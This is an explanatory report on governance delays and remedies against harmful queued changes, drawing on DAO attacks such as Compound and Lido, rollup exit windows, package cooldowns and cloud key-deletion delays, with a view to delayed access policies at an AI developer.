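People who learn that a dangerous change is queued need a remedy that works before the delay ends. Blockchain users have tried withdrawing their money, getting a veto holder to cancel the change, voting it down, bargaining with its backers, and halting or splitting the network. These remedies take from minutes to weeks, and some protect only the people who use them.

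### Leaving with one's money

Exit means withdrawing money, labour or cooperation before a change takes effect. A user who wants to leave doesn't have to persuade anyone or win a vote.

But users can protect only what they can withdraw. If a change would take their deposits, withdrawing them in time protects users completely. They can't withdraw the project's shared treasury, so if a change would spend it, they can sell their governance tokens, probably at a falling price, but the treasury is still lost. Similarly, an employee who resigns over a policy change does not protect the outsiders it endangers.

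Users also need to be able to withdraw before the delay ends, which is difficult at Lido, a project that stakes ether for its users. Staking means putting up ether as security for helping to run Ethereum, in return for rewards. At the end of 2025, Lido had about 24% of all staked ether. Users who deposit ether receive a token called stETH, which they can later exchange for ether. To pay out many deposits, Lido has to shut down some of its validators, the computers that confirm transactions. Ethereum limits how many validators can leave at a time, and Lido's *Dual Governance 101* warns that the queue can last weeks or months when it is busy.

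A two-day delay would therefore be useless in a mass exit, but a delay of several months on every upgrade would make the project very hard to run. Depositors also have no vote on upgrades. Holders of a separate token, LDO, decide on them, and a hostile majority of these holders could approve an upgrade that redirects depositors' withdrawals.

### Lido's dual governance

Lido uses a delay that grows as more depositors object. Lido's *GOOSE-2025 & EGGs-2025 Final Report* dates the activation of this system to July 2025. Normally, an approved change waits three days, plus another 24 hours before anyone can carry it out. Depositors can object by locking their stETH in an escrow contract, a program that holds it for them. The thresholds in the table come from Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance*.

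| Share of all stETH locked in protest | Effect |
|---|---|
| Less than 1% | The change can take effect after the usual four days |
| 1% | The delay becomes at least five days |
| Between 1% and 10% | The delay grows with the share, up to 45 days |
| 10%, still locked when the delay ends | No change can take effect until the objectors' stETH has become ether again |

Lido says the delay grows proportionally, so at 5.5%, halfway between the thresholds, it should be about 25 days. During that time, LDO holders can cancel the change, and satisfied objectors can take their tokens back.

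If the LDO holders persist and the objectors stay below 10%, the objectors can gain time to leave but can't block the change. The system gives depositors up to three days' notice that the delay is about to end, then opens a five-hour window in which anyone can carry out the pending changes.

Once objectors have locked 10% of all stETH, they can block the change for as long as their own exit takes, which Lido calls a "rage quit". The system converts all the locked stETH to ether, and nobody can back out. The ether goes into a contract that LDO holders do not control. After the exit is complete, LDO holders can go ahead with the upgrade, but it no longer affects the people who objected most.

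Those people then have to wait another 60 to 180 days for their ether. Each further consecutive rage quit adds 15 days, up to the maximum, so that nobody can easily paralyse the project by repeating the process. The wait also gives each depositor a reason to leave the protest to others, because someone who simply requests a withdrawal can collect the ether as soon as it is ready. But if everyone does that, the protest may not reach 1%, and Lido acknowledges that a change can then take effect while its opponents are still queuing to leave.

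Lido partly solves this by letting people protest from the withdrawal queue. Anyone who requests a withdrawal gets a receipt, which they can lock in the escrow contract without losing their place. Locked receipts count towards the thresholds. But if the protest leads to a rage quit, they also face the 60-day wait.

Objectors could also misuse the system. In Lido's forum thread *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, a participant asked whether stakers could delay a useful change merely because they disliked it. The reply was that even a delay requires locking 1% of all deposits, which is expensive. But locked stETH stays staked, and its owner can take it back after as little as five hours unless a rage quit has begun, so a delay may cost little for someone who already owns that much.

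Several committees can override the process, too. According to Lido's *LIP-28*, which LDO holders voted on in May 2025, five of six members of one committee can extend an emergency pause on withdrawals indefinitely during a protest. Normally, only a vote of LDO holders can lift that pause, but a rage quit blocks their votes from taking effect. A group of outsiders, the Tiebreaker Committee, can break the deadlock by reopening withdrawals or carrying out the blocked change.

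An emergency committee has even more power, because five of its seven members can switch dual governance off and return full control to LDO holders. Lido created this power in case someone found a serious bug, and planned to let it expire in June 2026. A later proposal on the forum was to extend it by a year, partly because AI tools were finding flaws in audited code faster than before. All seven members agreed to stay on. Depositors' right to leave therefore depends on the members using their power only for bugs.

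### Vetoes and the Venus majority

A veto holder can cancel a queued change without waiting for thousands of users to organize. A veto can protect a shared treasury as well as deposits.

The evidence for vetoes is encouraging but thin. Pahari and colleagues reviewed the 28 incidents surveyed by Feichtinger and colleagues and identified 16 that different governance rules would have prevented. In ten of these, the attacker acquired enough tokens to try to win a vote. Five of the ten attempts failed, and in all five a trusted party had the power to veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Ten cases are too few to show how much the veto itself contributed, and projects that appoint a veto holder may also be more careful in other ways. A veto holder may also fail to act, as happened at Yuan Finance, where the developers did not use their veto.

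Of the 24 DAOs in the Pahari study that vote on the blockchain, 11 give a veto to a named authority, usually a multisig. In the 24 that vote off the blockchain, the trusted party has a veto by default, because it can block a result by not carrying it out.

The drawback of a veto is that its holder can overrule the voters. In 2021, most of the votes cast at Venus, a lending project, supported a proposal that would have given its backers control of the treasury, and the veto holder cancelled it. Feichtinger and colleagues class the case as one in which the attacker paid for votes, so the veto seems justified there. But a veto works equally well against an honest majority. The same veto holder could have cancelled a popular proposal to spend less on the project's managers, and voters could have done little about it.

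A project can reduce this danger by spreading the veto among many people. Lido's *Governance Stack* describes Easy Track, a procedure for routine business in which a motion passes after 72 hours unless holders of 0.5% of all LDO object. Under this procedure, no individual committee can block a motion. Because silence counts as consent, Lido lets only approved multisigs start motions. Pahari and colleagues explain that without such a limit, an attacker could wear members down by making them block one harmful motion after another.

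### When voting is no remedy

Objectors can vote against a change only while voting is open. After that, they need a new proposal to reverse it, which must go through its own review, vote and delay. At Compound this takes at least a week, while an approved change waits only two days. A counter-proposal made after the vote will be too late to stop the change unless the execution delay is longer than the whole voting process.

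Even during the vote, objectors may have no realistic chance of blocking a change. Madhwal and colleagues found that in a typical DAO, the largest delegate holds about 42% of the delegated votes and the ten largest together hold about 98%.

Suppose a delegate with 42% of the voting power supports a harmful change. If every other delegate votes, opponents need more than 50 of the remaining 58 percentage points, or about 86%, to defeat it. If delegates with only half of that remaining power vote, the change passes by 42 to 29 even if they all oppose it.

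Objectors can't rely on blocking a change by not voting, either. Most DAOs have a quorum, the minimum number of votes needed for a result to count. Madhwal and colleagues could compare the quorum with the delegates' votes in 38 DAOs. In about two-thirds of them, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone.

The researchers stress that these figures do not show that any delegate has taken over a DAO. A large delegate may be the objectors' best hope, because persuading one person is quicker than persuading thousands, though attackers can approach the same person. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that delegates mostly vote with other people's tokens, so they lose little if an attack ruins the token's price. That could make them cheaper to bribe than the owners. But most delegates are publicly known and would risk their reputations and possibly prosecution.

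Publicity can stop an attack before anyone has to outvote it. In early 2022, someone borrowed a large number of MakerDAO's voting tokens, apparently to sway a decision, but returned them without voting after others noticed.

### Compound in July 2024

The Compound vote of July 2024 tested most of these remedies within a few days. A group called the Golden Boys, led by a trader known as Humpy, wanted Compound to put 499,000 of its COMP tokens, which carry votes at Compound and were worth about $24 million, into the group's goldCOMP vault. The stated purpose was to earn a return for COMP holders, but Rekt's *The Humpy Dance* says the proposal gave a Golden Boys multisig significant control over the tokens. By some estimates, Humpy would have had enough COMP to influence later votes.

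The group needed three attempts. Its proposals of May 6 and July 19 failed, and according to Blockworks' *Compound considers fee redistribution after $24M COMP truce*, OpenZeppelin flagged both as a possible coordinated attack. The third, Proposal 289, went to a vote days later. Pahari and colleagues found that fewer votes opposed each new attempt, probably because people assumed it would fail again.

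The opponents had also underestimated the group's holdings. Members of Compound's forum suspected that it held about 325,000 COMP, but 29 addresses had acquired 563,790 through exchanges over four months and borrowed another 118,089 from Compound. These addresses cast most of their votes in the last 34 minutes of voting.

The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, a margin of 48,555. Only 57 addresses took part. The group's tokens add up to 681,879, almost exactly the number of votes in favour, so hardly anyone else seems to have supported the proposal. The borrowed tokens were more than twice the margin, so Compound had apparently lent the group the votes it needed to win control of Compound's money.

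Other projects have rules that give opponents time to respond to late votes. Lido ends each vote with a phase in which people can only vote against a proposal or switch from yes to no. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. Pahari and colleagues think such a rule would probably have defeated Proposal 289. That seems likely because the result was close, although opponents would still have needed nearly 50,000 more votes.

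After the vote closed, opponents had two days to act before the timelock expired. Users could withdraw their deposits, but Proposal 289 threatened the treasury, not the deposits. Nobody had an independent veto. On July 28, the day the vote ended, delegates submitted Proposal 290, which would have let a community multisig cancel queued changes. But Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* points out that the delegates' defensive proposals would not have stopped Proposal 289 from taking effect.

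The proposer could still cancel Proposal 289, so its opponents bargained. On July 29, Bryan Colligan, Compound's head of business development, published a plan to pay 30% of the project's current and future reserves to people who staked their COMP. Haig reports in *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers* that Humpy had asked for this in return for cancelling the proposal. The two sides settled a day after the vote, before the timelock could have run out.

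It is unclear how much the opponents conceded in the settlement. Blockworks reports that they promised only to consider the staking product, which was already on Compound's roadmap. If so, they may have conceded little beyond what they already planned. But the product would pay COMP holders in proportion to what they staked, and the Golden Boys had just shown that they controlled a lot of COMP. An attacker who expects a settlement like this has a reason to start an attack even if it might fail.

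Compound's members later voted to appoint a veto holder. Pahari and colleagues argue that a veto of Proposal 289 would have been justified, and that simply having a veto holder would have discouraged the attempt. They found seven other DAOs, including the exchange Uniswap, with the same weaknesses: votes that anyone can quickly buy, no protection against late voting, and nobody to block the result. But the Golden Boys had followed Compound's rules, so a veto holder would have had to overrule a valid majority, on less obvious grounds than at Venus.

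### Luck and a threat at Indexed Finance

Members of Indexed Finance narrowly outvoted the first attack of November 2023, but six days after it began, a second attacker bought enough tokens to win. The members bargained from a stronger position because they could threaten to leave the second attacker with nothing.

The members' proposal to permanently lock the remaining tokens would take effect a day before the attacker's. If neither side backed down, nobody would get the money. The two sides negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions. The attacker withdrew the rival proposal and then collected the agreed $10,000 from an escrow contract, so neither side had to trust the other to go first. The members then gave control of the treasury to a multisig of former contributors.

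Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the escape partly to luck, since the first attacker bought too few tokens. The members were also lucky in their timing, because a proposal made two days later would have taken effect after the attacker's, and the attacker could have voted it down. Compound's opponents could not make a comparable threat, because nothing they proposed after the vote could take effect before Proposal 289.

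### Halting the network

A blockchain runs only while enough of its validators keep adding entries. If enough of them agree to stop, nobody, including a thief, can move assets on it.

Validators halted the Cosmos Hub for 24 hours in September 2026 after an attack on Neutron, a blockchain in the Cosmos family that had been in maintenance mode since June. *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (Toon, 2026) reports that the attacker spent $20,199 on governance tokens. The attacker staked them 12 minutes before voting closed on a fast-tracked proposal, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026). The proposal, titled "AI Agent Takeover", passed and gave the attacker control of two applications with about $9.5 million in assets, roughly 470 times what the tokens had cost.

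Neutron's operators paused the network, which trapped an estimated $5 million. But the attacker had already moved some of the money to the Cosmos Hub, a larger network that connects Neutron to related networks. The Hub's validators halted the Hub for 24 hours and 48 minutes. During the halt, they arranged to move the attacker's ATOM, the Hub's currency, to a multisig run by companies that operate validators.

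Toon puts the amount of ATOM at about 1.2 million, worth over $2.2 million, while White gives 1.73 million in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. The lower figure fits better with the other sums. The attacker still took about $1.8 million, less than a fifth of the total but about 90 times the cost of the tokens.

The validators acted after the theft had begun, so the halt only limited the damage. If the change had waited even a day after the vote, they could have paused Neutron before any money moved, and the Hub might have stayed open. Everyone who used the Hub lost access to their money for a day because of an attack on a different network.

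Validators who can halt a network and empty a thief's account can also use those powers against innocent users. They could freeze a competitor's funds, or halt the network to keep users from leaving while a harmful change is pending. A halt also becomes harder to arrange as a network gains more independent validators, although having more of them is normally considered a strength.

### Splitting the network

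Objectors who can't stop a change can sometimes keep running the old software while everyone else runs the new version. This splits the network into two, which share a history up to the split and then diverge.

The best-known split followed the 2016 theft of about $50 million in ether from a fund called The DAO. Most of the Ethereum community adopted new rules to undo the theft. A minority refused because they thought nobody should rewrite the record, even to reverse a theft, and their version still operates as Ethereum Classic.

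In a split, neither side has to win a vote, and people who held the network's currency before the split have it on both networks afterwards. But each network has fewer users than the original, and Pahari and colleagues note that splitting can reduce a network's value and security. Objectors also need enough developers, validators and exchanges to support their version. Two days is very little time to recruit them, although the threat of a split may influence people sooner. A split is possible only because anyone can copy a blockchain's record and software, and most organizations have no equivalent.

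### The remedies compared

The speeds in the table assume that somebody has already noticed the change.

| Remedy | Who holds it | How fast it works | How people can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Each user, for their own money | Minutes to months, depending on withdrawals | Managers can pause withdrawals until the change takes effect |
| Lengthening the delay, as at Lido | Depositors with at least 1% of stETH | At once when they reach the threshold | Large depositors can hold up useful changes |
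| Veto | A named person or committee | As soon as enough members sign | The holder can overrule an honest majority |
| Voting against the change | Token holders and their delegates | By the end of the vote | Attackers can buy, borrow or bribe their way to a majority |
| Counter-proposal after the vote | Members with enough votes to propose and pass it | At least a week at Compound | An attacker can use one to undo a fair result |
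| Bargaining | Anyone with something to offer or threaten | About a day at Compound | Attackers can create a threat in order to be paid |
| Halting the network | Enough validators acting together | Hours, if they can reach each other | Validators can freeze or take an innocent person's money |
| Splitting the network | A group able to run its own version | Probably weeks | A faction can use the threat to get its way |

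## How long the delay should be and what it costs

The delay has to be longer than the total time it takes to notice a change, understand it, organize a response and carry it out.

Suppose an AI developer's policy changes wait 72 hours before taking effect, and somebody queues one at 18:00 on a Friday. The employee who reviews the queue opens it at 10:00 on Monday and works out by noon that the edit would let one person copy the model's weights. The employee then needs until 16:00 to convince a veto committee that the edit is not a clerical error. A veto requires three signatures, and because one committee member is on a plane, the third arrives at 20:00, two hours after the change took effect.

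The same change queued on a Tuesday morning would have failed a day before the delay ended. Whoever queues a change chooses when, so the delay has to be long enough to allow for a holiday weekend, or the company has to count only working days.

### A simple model

A rough way to compare delays is to multiply three probabilities:

chance of stopping a bad change = chance that somebody notices it × chance that the response finishes in time × chance that the remedy works

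Each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | Noticed | In time | Remedy works | Change stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay, weak remedy | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Longer delay, weak remedy | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Short delay, real veto | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Longer delay, real veto | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.68 |

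With these numbers, a real veto helps about twice as much as a longer delay. If the remedy stayed weak, even an endless delay would stop only 40% of bad changes, because it can't raise the middle term above 1. If nobody reads the queue, the first term is zero and the length of the delay doesn't matter.

The terms in the formula are not fully independent. A longer delay also makes it more likely that somebody notices the change, since a person who checks the queue every Monday can miss an entry that lasts two days. Appointing a veto committee may raise the middle term too, because the committee can act quickly. A skilled attacker will try to lower all three terms at once by disguising the change, queuing it at a bad moment and keeping the veto holders busy.

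### How quickly people have responded

The best data on response times come from thefts already under way. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 blockchain incidents from 2016 to 2026. They judged that an emergency power, such as a pause or a freeze, could have applied in 601 of them, and found that somebody used such a power in 130. They could verify the timing in 52 cases.

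| Who acted | Cases | Typical time to contain the incident |
|---|---|---|
| A small group of key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes |
| A council with delegated powers | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes |
| A full vote or community decision | 5 | Days to weeks |

These times are measured from the first credible alert, so they leave out the time the theft went unnoticed, which was six days for the $625 million theft from the Ronin bridge in 2022. The 52 cases also include only incidents in which somebody intervened, and in most of the 601 nobody did. A project that set its delay at 30 minutes because of the first row would be assuming that there would be an alert and someone willing to respond, and even then the response would come too late about half the time.

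The votes in the last row mostly recovered money that others had already secured. When a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, in May 2025, validators first froze $162 million by refusing to process the thief's transactions. A later vote authorized the return of the frozen money. In another case, changing the Gnosis network's rules to recover stolen assets took about 30 days.

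Contesting a queued change differs from stopping a theft. During a theft, money is visibly leaving and few people dispute what is happening, so the key holders can pause the project first and investigate later. A queued change has not hurt anyone yet, so its readers have to predict what it would do. Its proposer can argue back, and the people who can cancel it may work with the proposer every day. But nobody loses anything while they deliberate, as long as they finish before the deadline. The 30 to 90 minutes are therefore best read as the time needed for the last step, after everybody agrees.

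A fast response doesn't always work, either. During a wave of thefts in November 2025, Sonic Labs froze a suspected attacker's addresses within two hours. Elem and Talmon report that 78.5% of the funds were lost anyway, because the attacker had signed permissions that let another, unfrozen address move them. At Balancer, the exchange where the thefts began, the team could pause its newer pools but not some older ones, because the power to pause those had expired.

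An AI developer would learn more from timing its own drills than from these medians. It should base the delay on the slowest drills, including one that starts on a Friday evening, because an attacker will look for the conditions that slowed them.

### Exit windows on Ethereum's scaling networks

Some of the most explicit standards for delays apply to rollups, networks that process transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and post the results to it. A contract on Ethereum holds users' money, and whoever can upgrade that contract may be able to take the money.

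L2BEAT, an organization that rates these networks, gives a network credit for only part of its delay. L2BEAT's *The Risk Rosette Framework* defines the exit window as the upgrade delay minus the time users need to leave. A network with a seven-day delay can truthfully advertise a week's notice, but its users have no exit window if leaving also takes seven days. By this measure, the one-to-three-day delays that Pahari and colleagues found in DAOs may give users no exit window if a project is slow to leave.

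L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* grades networks by how far users have to trust the people who run them. For Stage 1, users must have at least seven days to leave before an upgrade takes effect, unless the upgrade comes from a security council, which can act instantly but needs at least eight members and a 75% threshold. Stage 2 requires 30 days, even for upgrades that a DAO has approved. The exception is a bug that the blockchain itself has detected, such as when the system accepts two valid proofs that contradict each other. The framework calls 30 days an "ample time frame" for users to react but does not derive the number.

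Most networks fall far short of either standard. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) examined 129 projects that L2BEAT tracks and found that about 86% allowed instant upgrades with no exit window.

### The seven-day challenge period

L2BEAT has published the calculation behind another common delay, the challenge period of optimistic rollups, which has usually lasted seven days. These rollups treat the results they post as correct unless somebody proves otherwise during this period. If nobody disproves a false result in that time, a thief can use it to withdraw other people's money.

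L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* explains that the week mainly allows for an attack on Ethereum itself, in which a majority of validators keep the challenge off the blockchain. The rest of the community would then have to split the network and exclude those validators. L2BEAT allows one day to detect the attack, five to agree on, write and activate the new software, and one to carry out the dispute, which people often assume is the reason for the week.

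The five days allowed for a response are mostly a guess. L2BEAT says that, as far as it knows, nobody has worked out the details of such a response, and a commenter pointed out that the split after the 2016 theft from The DAO took nearly a month. One day for detection is also optimistic if the attack comes in short bursts. A dispute can take about 70 moves, half of them by the honest side, and an attacker who delays each of those 35 by about five hours uses up the whole week.

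In April 2026 L2BEAT lowered the minimum for Stage 1 to five days and kept seven for Stage 2. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* drops the attack by a majority of validators from the Stage 1 calculation and adds up two smaller threats:

- One day covers an attacker who bribes the people assembling blocks to leave the challenge out. Against someone willing to spend $100 billion on bribes, a defender could get the challenge included within a day by offering a fee of about $14 million.
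- Four days cover technical failures and attacks on Ethereum's communications. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, had suggested a limit of 12 hours based on the worst incidents so far, and L2BEAT multiplied it by eight.

L2BEAT ignores the larger attack because Stage 1 networks already accept a more likely danger, a security council that can upgrade them instantly. Waiting two extra days to protect against an unlikely threat makes little sense while a few key holders can skip the wait.

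The update also describes a mistake that anyone setting a delay could repeat. Arbitrum One, a large rollup, had a challenge period of six days and eight hours instead of seven days. Its settings measured the period in blocks and assumed that Ethereum added one every 13 seconds. When Ethereum later moved to 12 seconds, the period became shorter without anybody editing it.

Long challenge periods cost money because they tie up funds. Many users don't want to wait a week for a withdrawal, so they pay a firm to advance the money and wait in their place. Base's *Faster Withdrawals* describes a cut from seven days to five, which frees these firms' money sooner and so reduces the fees they charge. Withdrawals backed by two different kinds of proof wait only one day.

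### Waiting before installing new software

Software developers have begun to use delays against a threat that is much better documented. Most programs depend on packages, which are code that other people publish and update, and many projects install the updates automatically. An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can release a malicious version that spreads to thousands of projects before anybody notices. A cooldown makes a project's tools ignore a new version until it has been public for a set time.

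People usually find these attacks quickly. Malicious versions of axios, a package with more than 100 million downloads a week, came out on March 31, 2026. According to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026), they were discovered about three hours later, and the packages in the earlier s1ngularity attack were available for about four hours. A 12-hour wait would have blocked both. Half of the organizations Datadog studied had used at least one package within a day of its release.

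GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the malicious releases. Security engineer William Woodruff's *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks he examined had a window of less than a week. A seven-day wait would presumably not have stopped the other two.

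People have chosen quite different delays based on similar evidence. The JavaScript installer pnpm has a default of 24 hours, according to VPN Central's *pnpm 11 adds a 24-hour package delay*. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a three-day default for Dependabot, a service that proposes updates to projects. Tassio (2026), who analysed how long the malware in GitHub's advisory database went undetected, recommends eight days.

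Many projects had picked a week before GitHub set a default. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 135 popular projects that had turned the feature on. Of the 244 general delays these projects set, 64.3% were exactly seven days. A few projects later raised their delay from three or four days to seven, and none shortened theirs. But of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checker, so many projects probably didn't work out their own figure. The researchers say their data don't show that either three or seven days is best.

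These detection times cover only attacks that somebody detected. Datadog expects patient attackers to write malware that stays inactive until the cooldown ends. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to discover the attack. If everyone waited a week, malware that shows itself only after installation could go unnoticed for that week. Automated scanners partly solve this problem because they can examine new releases without needing anyone to install them first, but they find only what their rules describe.

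That objection is much stronger for a policy queue. While some people wait to install a malicious package, others are already running it and may notice what it does. Nobody experiences a queued policy change before it activates, so people can find a problem only by reading the entry or simulating its effects. The three hours at axios therefore don't show that a day is plenty for a company's own queue.

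### The Compound bug of 2021

Delays also hold up repairs. On September 29, 2021, an upgrade to Compound called Proposal 62 changed the contract that pays users rewards in COMP tokens, and a bug in the new code let some users claim far more than they were due. Within hours they had claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). Robert Leshner, the founder of the company behind Compound, said that nobody had an administrator's power to stop the payments and that any change to the code would take seven days.

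Leshner put the worst case at 280,000 COMP, the amount in the faulty contract. But a second contract held more than 200,000 COMP due to move to the first, and anyone could trigger the transfer. Rekt's *Compound* describes the team waiting for the fix and hoping nobody would notice. Three and a half days after the bug appeared, somebody triggered the transfer and exposed another $68.8 million.

Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reports that within hours of the bug's discovery, a member submitted Proposal 63 to switch the rewards off temporarily. It won the vote, but its author cancelled it on October 6 because it would have broken other programs that collect COMP for their users. A more careful fix, Proposal 64, took effect on October 8, nine days after the faulty upgrade.

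By October 14, users had returned 163,000 COMP and another 130,000 had never left the contract, so about 200,000 were still missing. Tally Newsletter's *Issue 47* put the missing amount at 190,000 COMP, worth about $60 million. Rekt's figure of $147 million is higher because it includes all the tokens the bug exposed, even those that users returned or never claimed.

The timelock accounted for only two of Compound's seven days. Without it, a fix submitted on the first day would still have taken five days, and the second batch of tokens became exposed after three and a half. Compound needed a way to pause the payments immediately, which is a tightening change. Even a pause would have had a drawback, since some members voted against Proposal 63 because they thought keeping other programs running mattered more than the remaining tokens.

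The seven-day process also hadn't caught the bug. Several members had checked Proposal 62, and it passed with 729,781 votes in favour and none against. A longer wait would have helped only if somebody had used it to test the code. Compound's members later discussed better testing and simulation. Tally Newsletter suggests a fast-track vote with a shorter delay and a higher approval threshold.

### One delay or several

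The model gives a rough way to decide whether a longer delay is worth its cost. In the invented example, the longer delay raised the chance of stopping a bad change from 0.28 to 0.38. If one queued change in 1,000 is malicious and would do $100 million of harm, the extra time prevents an average of $10,000 of harm per change (0.001 × 0.10 × $100 million). The longer delay is then worthwhile if holding up a typical change costs less than $10,000. If a malicious change could do at most $1 million of harm, the benefit is at most $100, and an hour of an engineer's idle time could cost more than that.

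The main argument for grading delays by severity is that a uniform delay will be either too short for a company's most dangerous changes or too long for its trivial ones. People who have to wait a week to correct a group's name will also start asking for exceptions.

A uniform delay is simpler, though, and nobody can shorten it by mislabelling a change. Dependabot lets projects set different waits for major, minor and patch releases, patches being the smallest. Tanaka and colleagues found that each of these settings appeared in fewer than 10% of the configurations. The median waits were 21 days for major releases, seven for minor releases and three for patches. Projects later changed these settings 16 times, each time by removing them. Shorter waits for smaller releases may be sensible for avoiding updates that accidentally break things, but the publisher decides what to call a release. An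 attacker who controls the publisher's account can call the malware a patch and wait three days instead of 21.

Graded delays are safer when the grade depends on a fact that software can check. L2BEAT's exception for contradictory proofs works this way, as does Base's one-day route for withdrawals with two proofs. The software would also have to add up small changes. If only increases of more than 10% face the long delay, somebody can avoid it by raising a limit by 9% ten times, which more than doubles the limit.

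A company probably needs only a few delay lengths. Changes that tighten security could take effect immediately, and ordinary changes that loosen it could take effect after seven days. A 30-day delay would suit changes that nobody can undo, such as permission to copy model weights, and changes that weaken the delay itself, such as shortening it or removing a veto holder. Any change that the software can't classify should get the longest delay, which gives people a reason to write edits it can classify.

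Under Lido's method, objections lengthen the delay, so nobody has to judge a change's severity in advance. But somebody still has to notice a dangerous change and object during the initial wait, so even the minimum delay has to be long enough for a reader who first sees the entry on Monday morning to object.

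## Enforcing a delay inside a company that owns its servers

A public blockchain can enforce a delay against its own administrators because many independent computers run the timelock's code. If the owner of one computer altered the code to skip the wait, the other computers would reject the result. A company's administrators, by contrast, control the machines that apply the access policy, the clock that measures the delay and the records of queued changes. Someone with enough privileges could change the date on an entry, set the clock forward a week or replace the program that checks the queue.

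An internal rule of this kind failed in May 2025 at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. At around 3:15 a.m., somebody changed Grok's instructions to make it give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat quotes xAI's statement that its code review process for such changes "was circumvented in this incident". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had already blamed an unauthorized change for Grok's behaviour that February. Whoever got around the review could probably have got around a waiting period in the same software.

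### Delays already in use

Several delays in ordinary computing restrain people who would otherwise have full control. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes one that protects against a thief who has both a phone and its passcode. Away from familiar places such as home or work, anyone changing the passcode or the Apple Account password must pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour and pass a second check. The hour gives the owner time to mark the phone as lost. Turning the protection off requires the same wait, and Apple doesn't allow these changes through its account website.

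By default, the iPhone's delay does not apply in familiar places, and it may end early when the phone arrives at one. This is convenient for the owner but gives little protection against a thief in the same office. An AI developer that waived its delay for anyone on the company network would exempt the insiders it most needs to restrain. iPhone owners can choose to have the delay everywhere, but this makes technical support harder. The University System of New Hampshire's help desk warns in *Security Delays with Stolen Device Protection* that it can't properly troubleshoot a phone during the delay, because even signing out of an account takes an hour.

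Cloud companies delay the deletion of encryption keys because nobody can read the encrypted data once the key is gone. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires a wait of 7 to 30 days, during which the customer can cancel. The key stops working as soon as somebody schedules its deletion, so a customer that forgot that its payroll system needs the key may find out when payroll fails, while it can still recover the key. A company can't test a change that loosens security by letting it take effect during the wait, because the test would give people the access that the delay is supposed to withhold.

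Google sets the delay when a customer creates a key. According to Google Cloud, it is 30 days by default and at least 24 hours for most keys, and it can't be changed later. Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction* explains how a customer can require a longer minimum, up to 120 days, for all its new keys. But the customer's own policy administrator sets that minimum and can presumably lower it. When Google Cloud added a similar delay for stored secrets such as passwords, it also added an alert for attempts to destroy one, to give administrators a better chance of intervening in time.

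Microsoft keeps deleted keys recoverable for 7 to 90 days, but by default a user with a special permission can destroy them immediately. The delay therefore protects against careless employees but not against those who hold that permission. An optional setting called purge protection prevents anyone from destroying the keys early. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* states that nobody can override the setting, "including Microsoft".

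AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes a similar choice for stored files. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock. The AWS web console requests the override by default, so these users can delete a locked file there without deliberately overriding the lock. In compliance mode, not even the root user, the account's most powerful login, can delete a locked file early. Users can extend the lock but not shorten it.

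AWS requires a cooling-off period of at least 72 hours before a compliance lock on backups becomes permanent. Tightening changes should normally take effect immediately, but a delay makes sense here because the lock is irreversible, and a customer who locks in the wrong settings could pay for unwanted backups indefinitely. The lock prevents deletion, but other Amazon tools can still share some locked backups unless the customer separately forbids it, which matters when the backups contain model weights.

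The internet's naming system has a delay that works more like a blockchain's. Computers called resolvers look up website addresses, and many of them check digital signatures on the answers, starting from a few public keys they already trust, called trust anchors. A thief who stole a matching private key could use it to introduce a new key and keep control even after the owner cancelled the stolen one.

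*Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (StJohns, 2007) sets out a defence against stolen keys that became an internet standard. A resolver waits at least 30 days before trusting a new key. If a thief uses a stolen key to introduce a new one, and the owner revokes the stolen key during that time, the resolver rejects the new key too. Revocation is immediate, but it requires the private key being revoked, so the thief can't revoke the owner's other keys.

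Each resolver runs its own timer, so the owner of the keys can't shorten the wait. But the timers don't all start together, and Hardaker notes that the standard deliberately doesn't tell owners how long to wait before relying only on a new key. StJohns acknowledges that a thief who intercepts one resolver's traffic can hide the revocation from that resolver. Somebody could similarly show one reader of a company's queue a false copy, so readers should compare their copies.

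| Delay | Who enforces it | Who could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing iPhone security settings | The phone's software | By default, someone with the passcode in a familiar place |
| Deleting an AWS key | AWS | Nobody at the customer, though perhaps AWS |
| Deleting a Google key | Google | Nobody at the customer, once the key exists |
| Deleting a Microsoft key | Microsoft | A user with the special permission, unless purge protection is on |
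| Deleting files or backups under an AWS compliance lock | AWS | Someone who can close the customer's account |
| Trusting a new key in internet naming | Each resolver | Presumably each resolver's operator, for that resolver only |

### A delayed access policy for an AI developer

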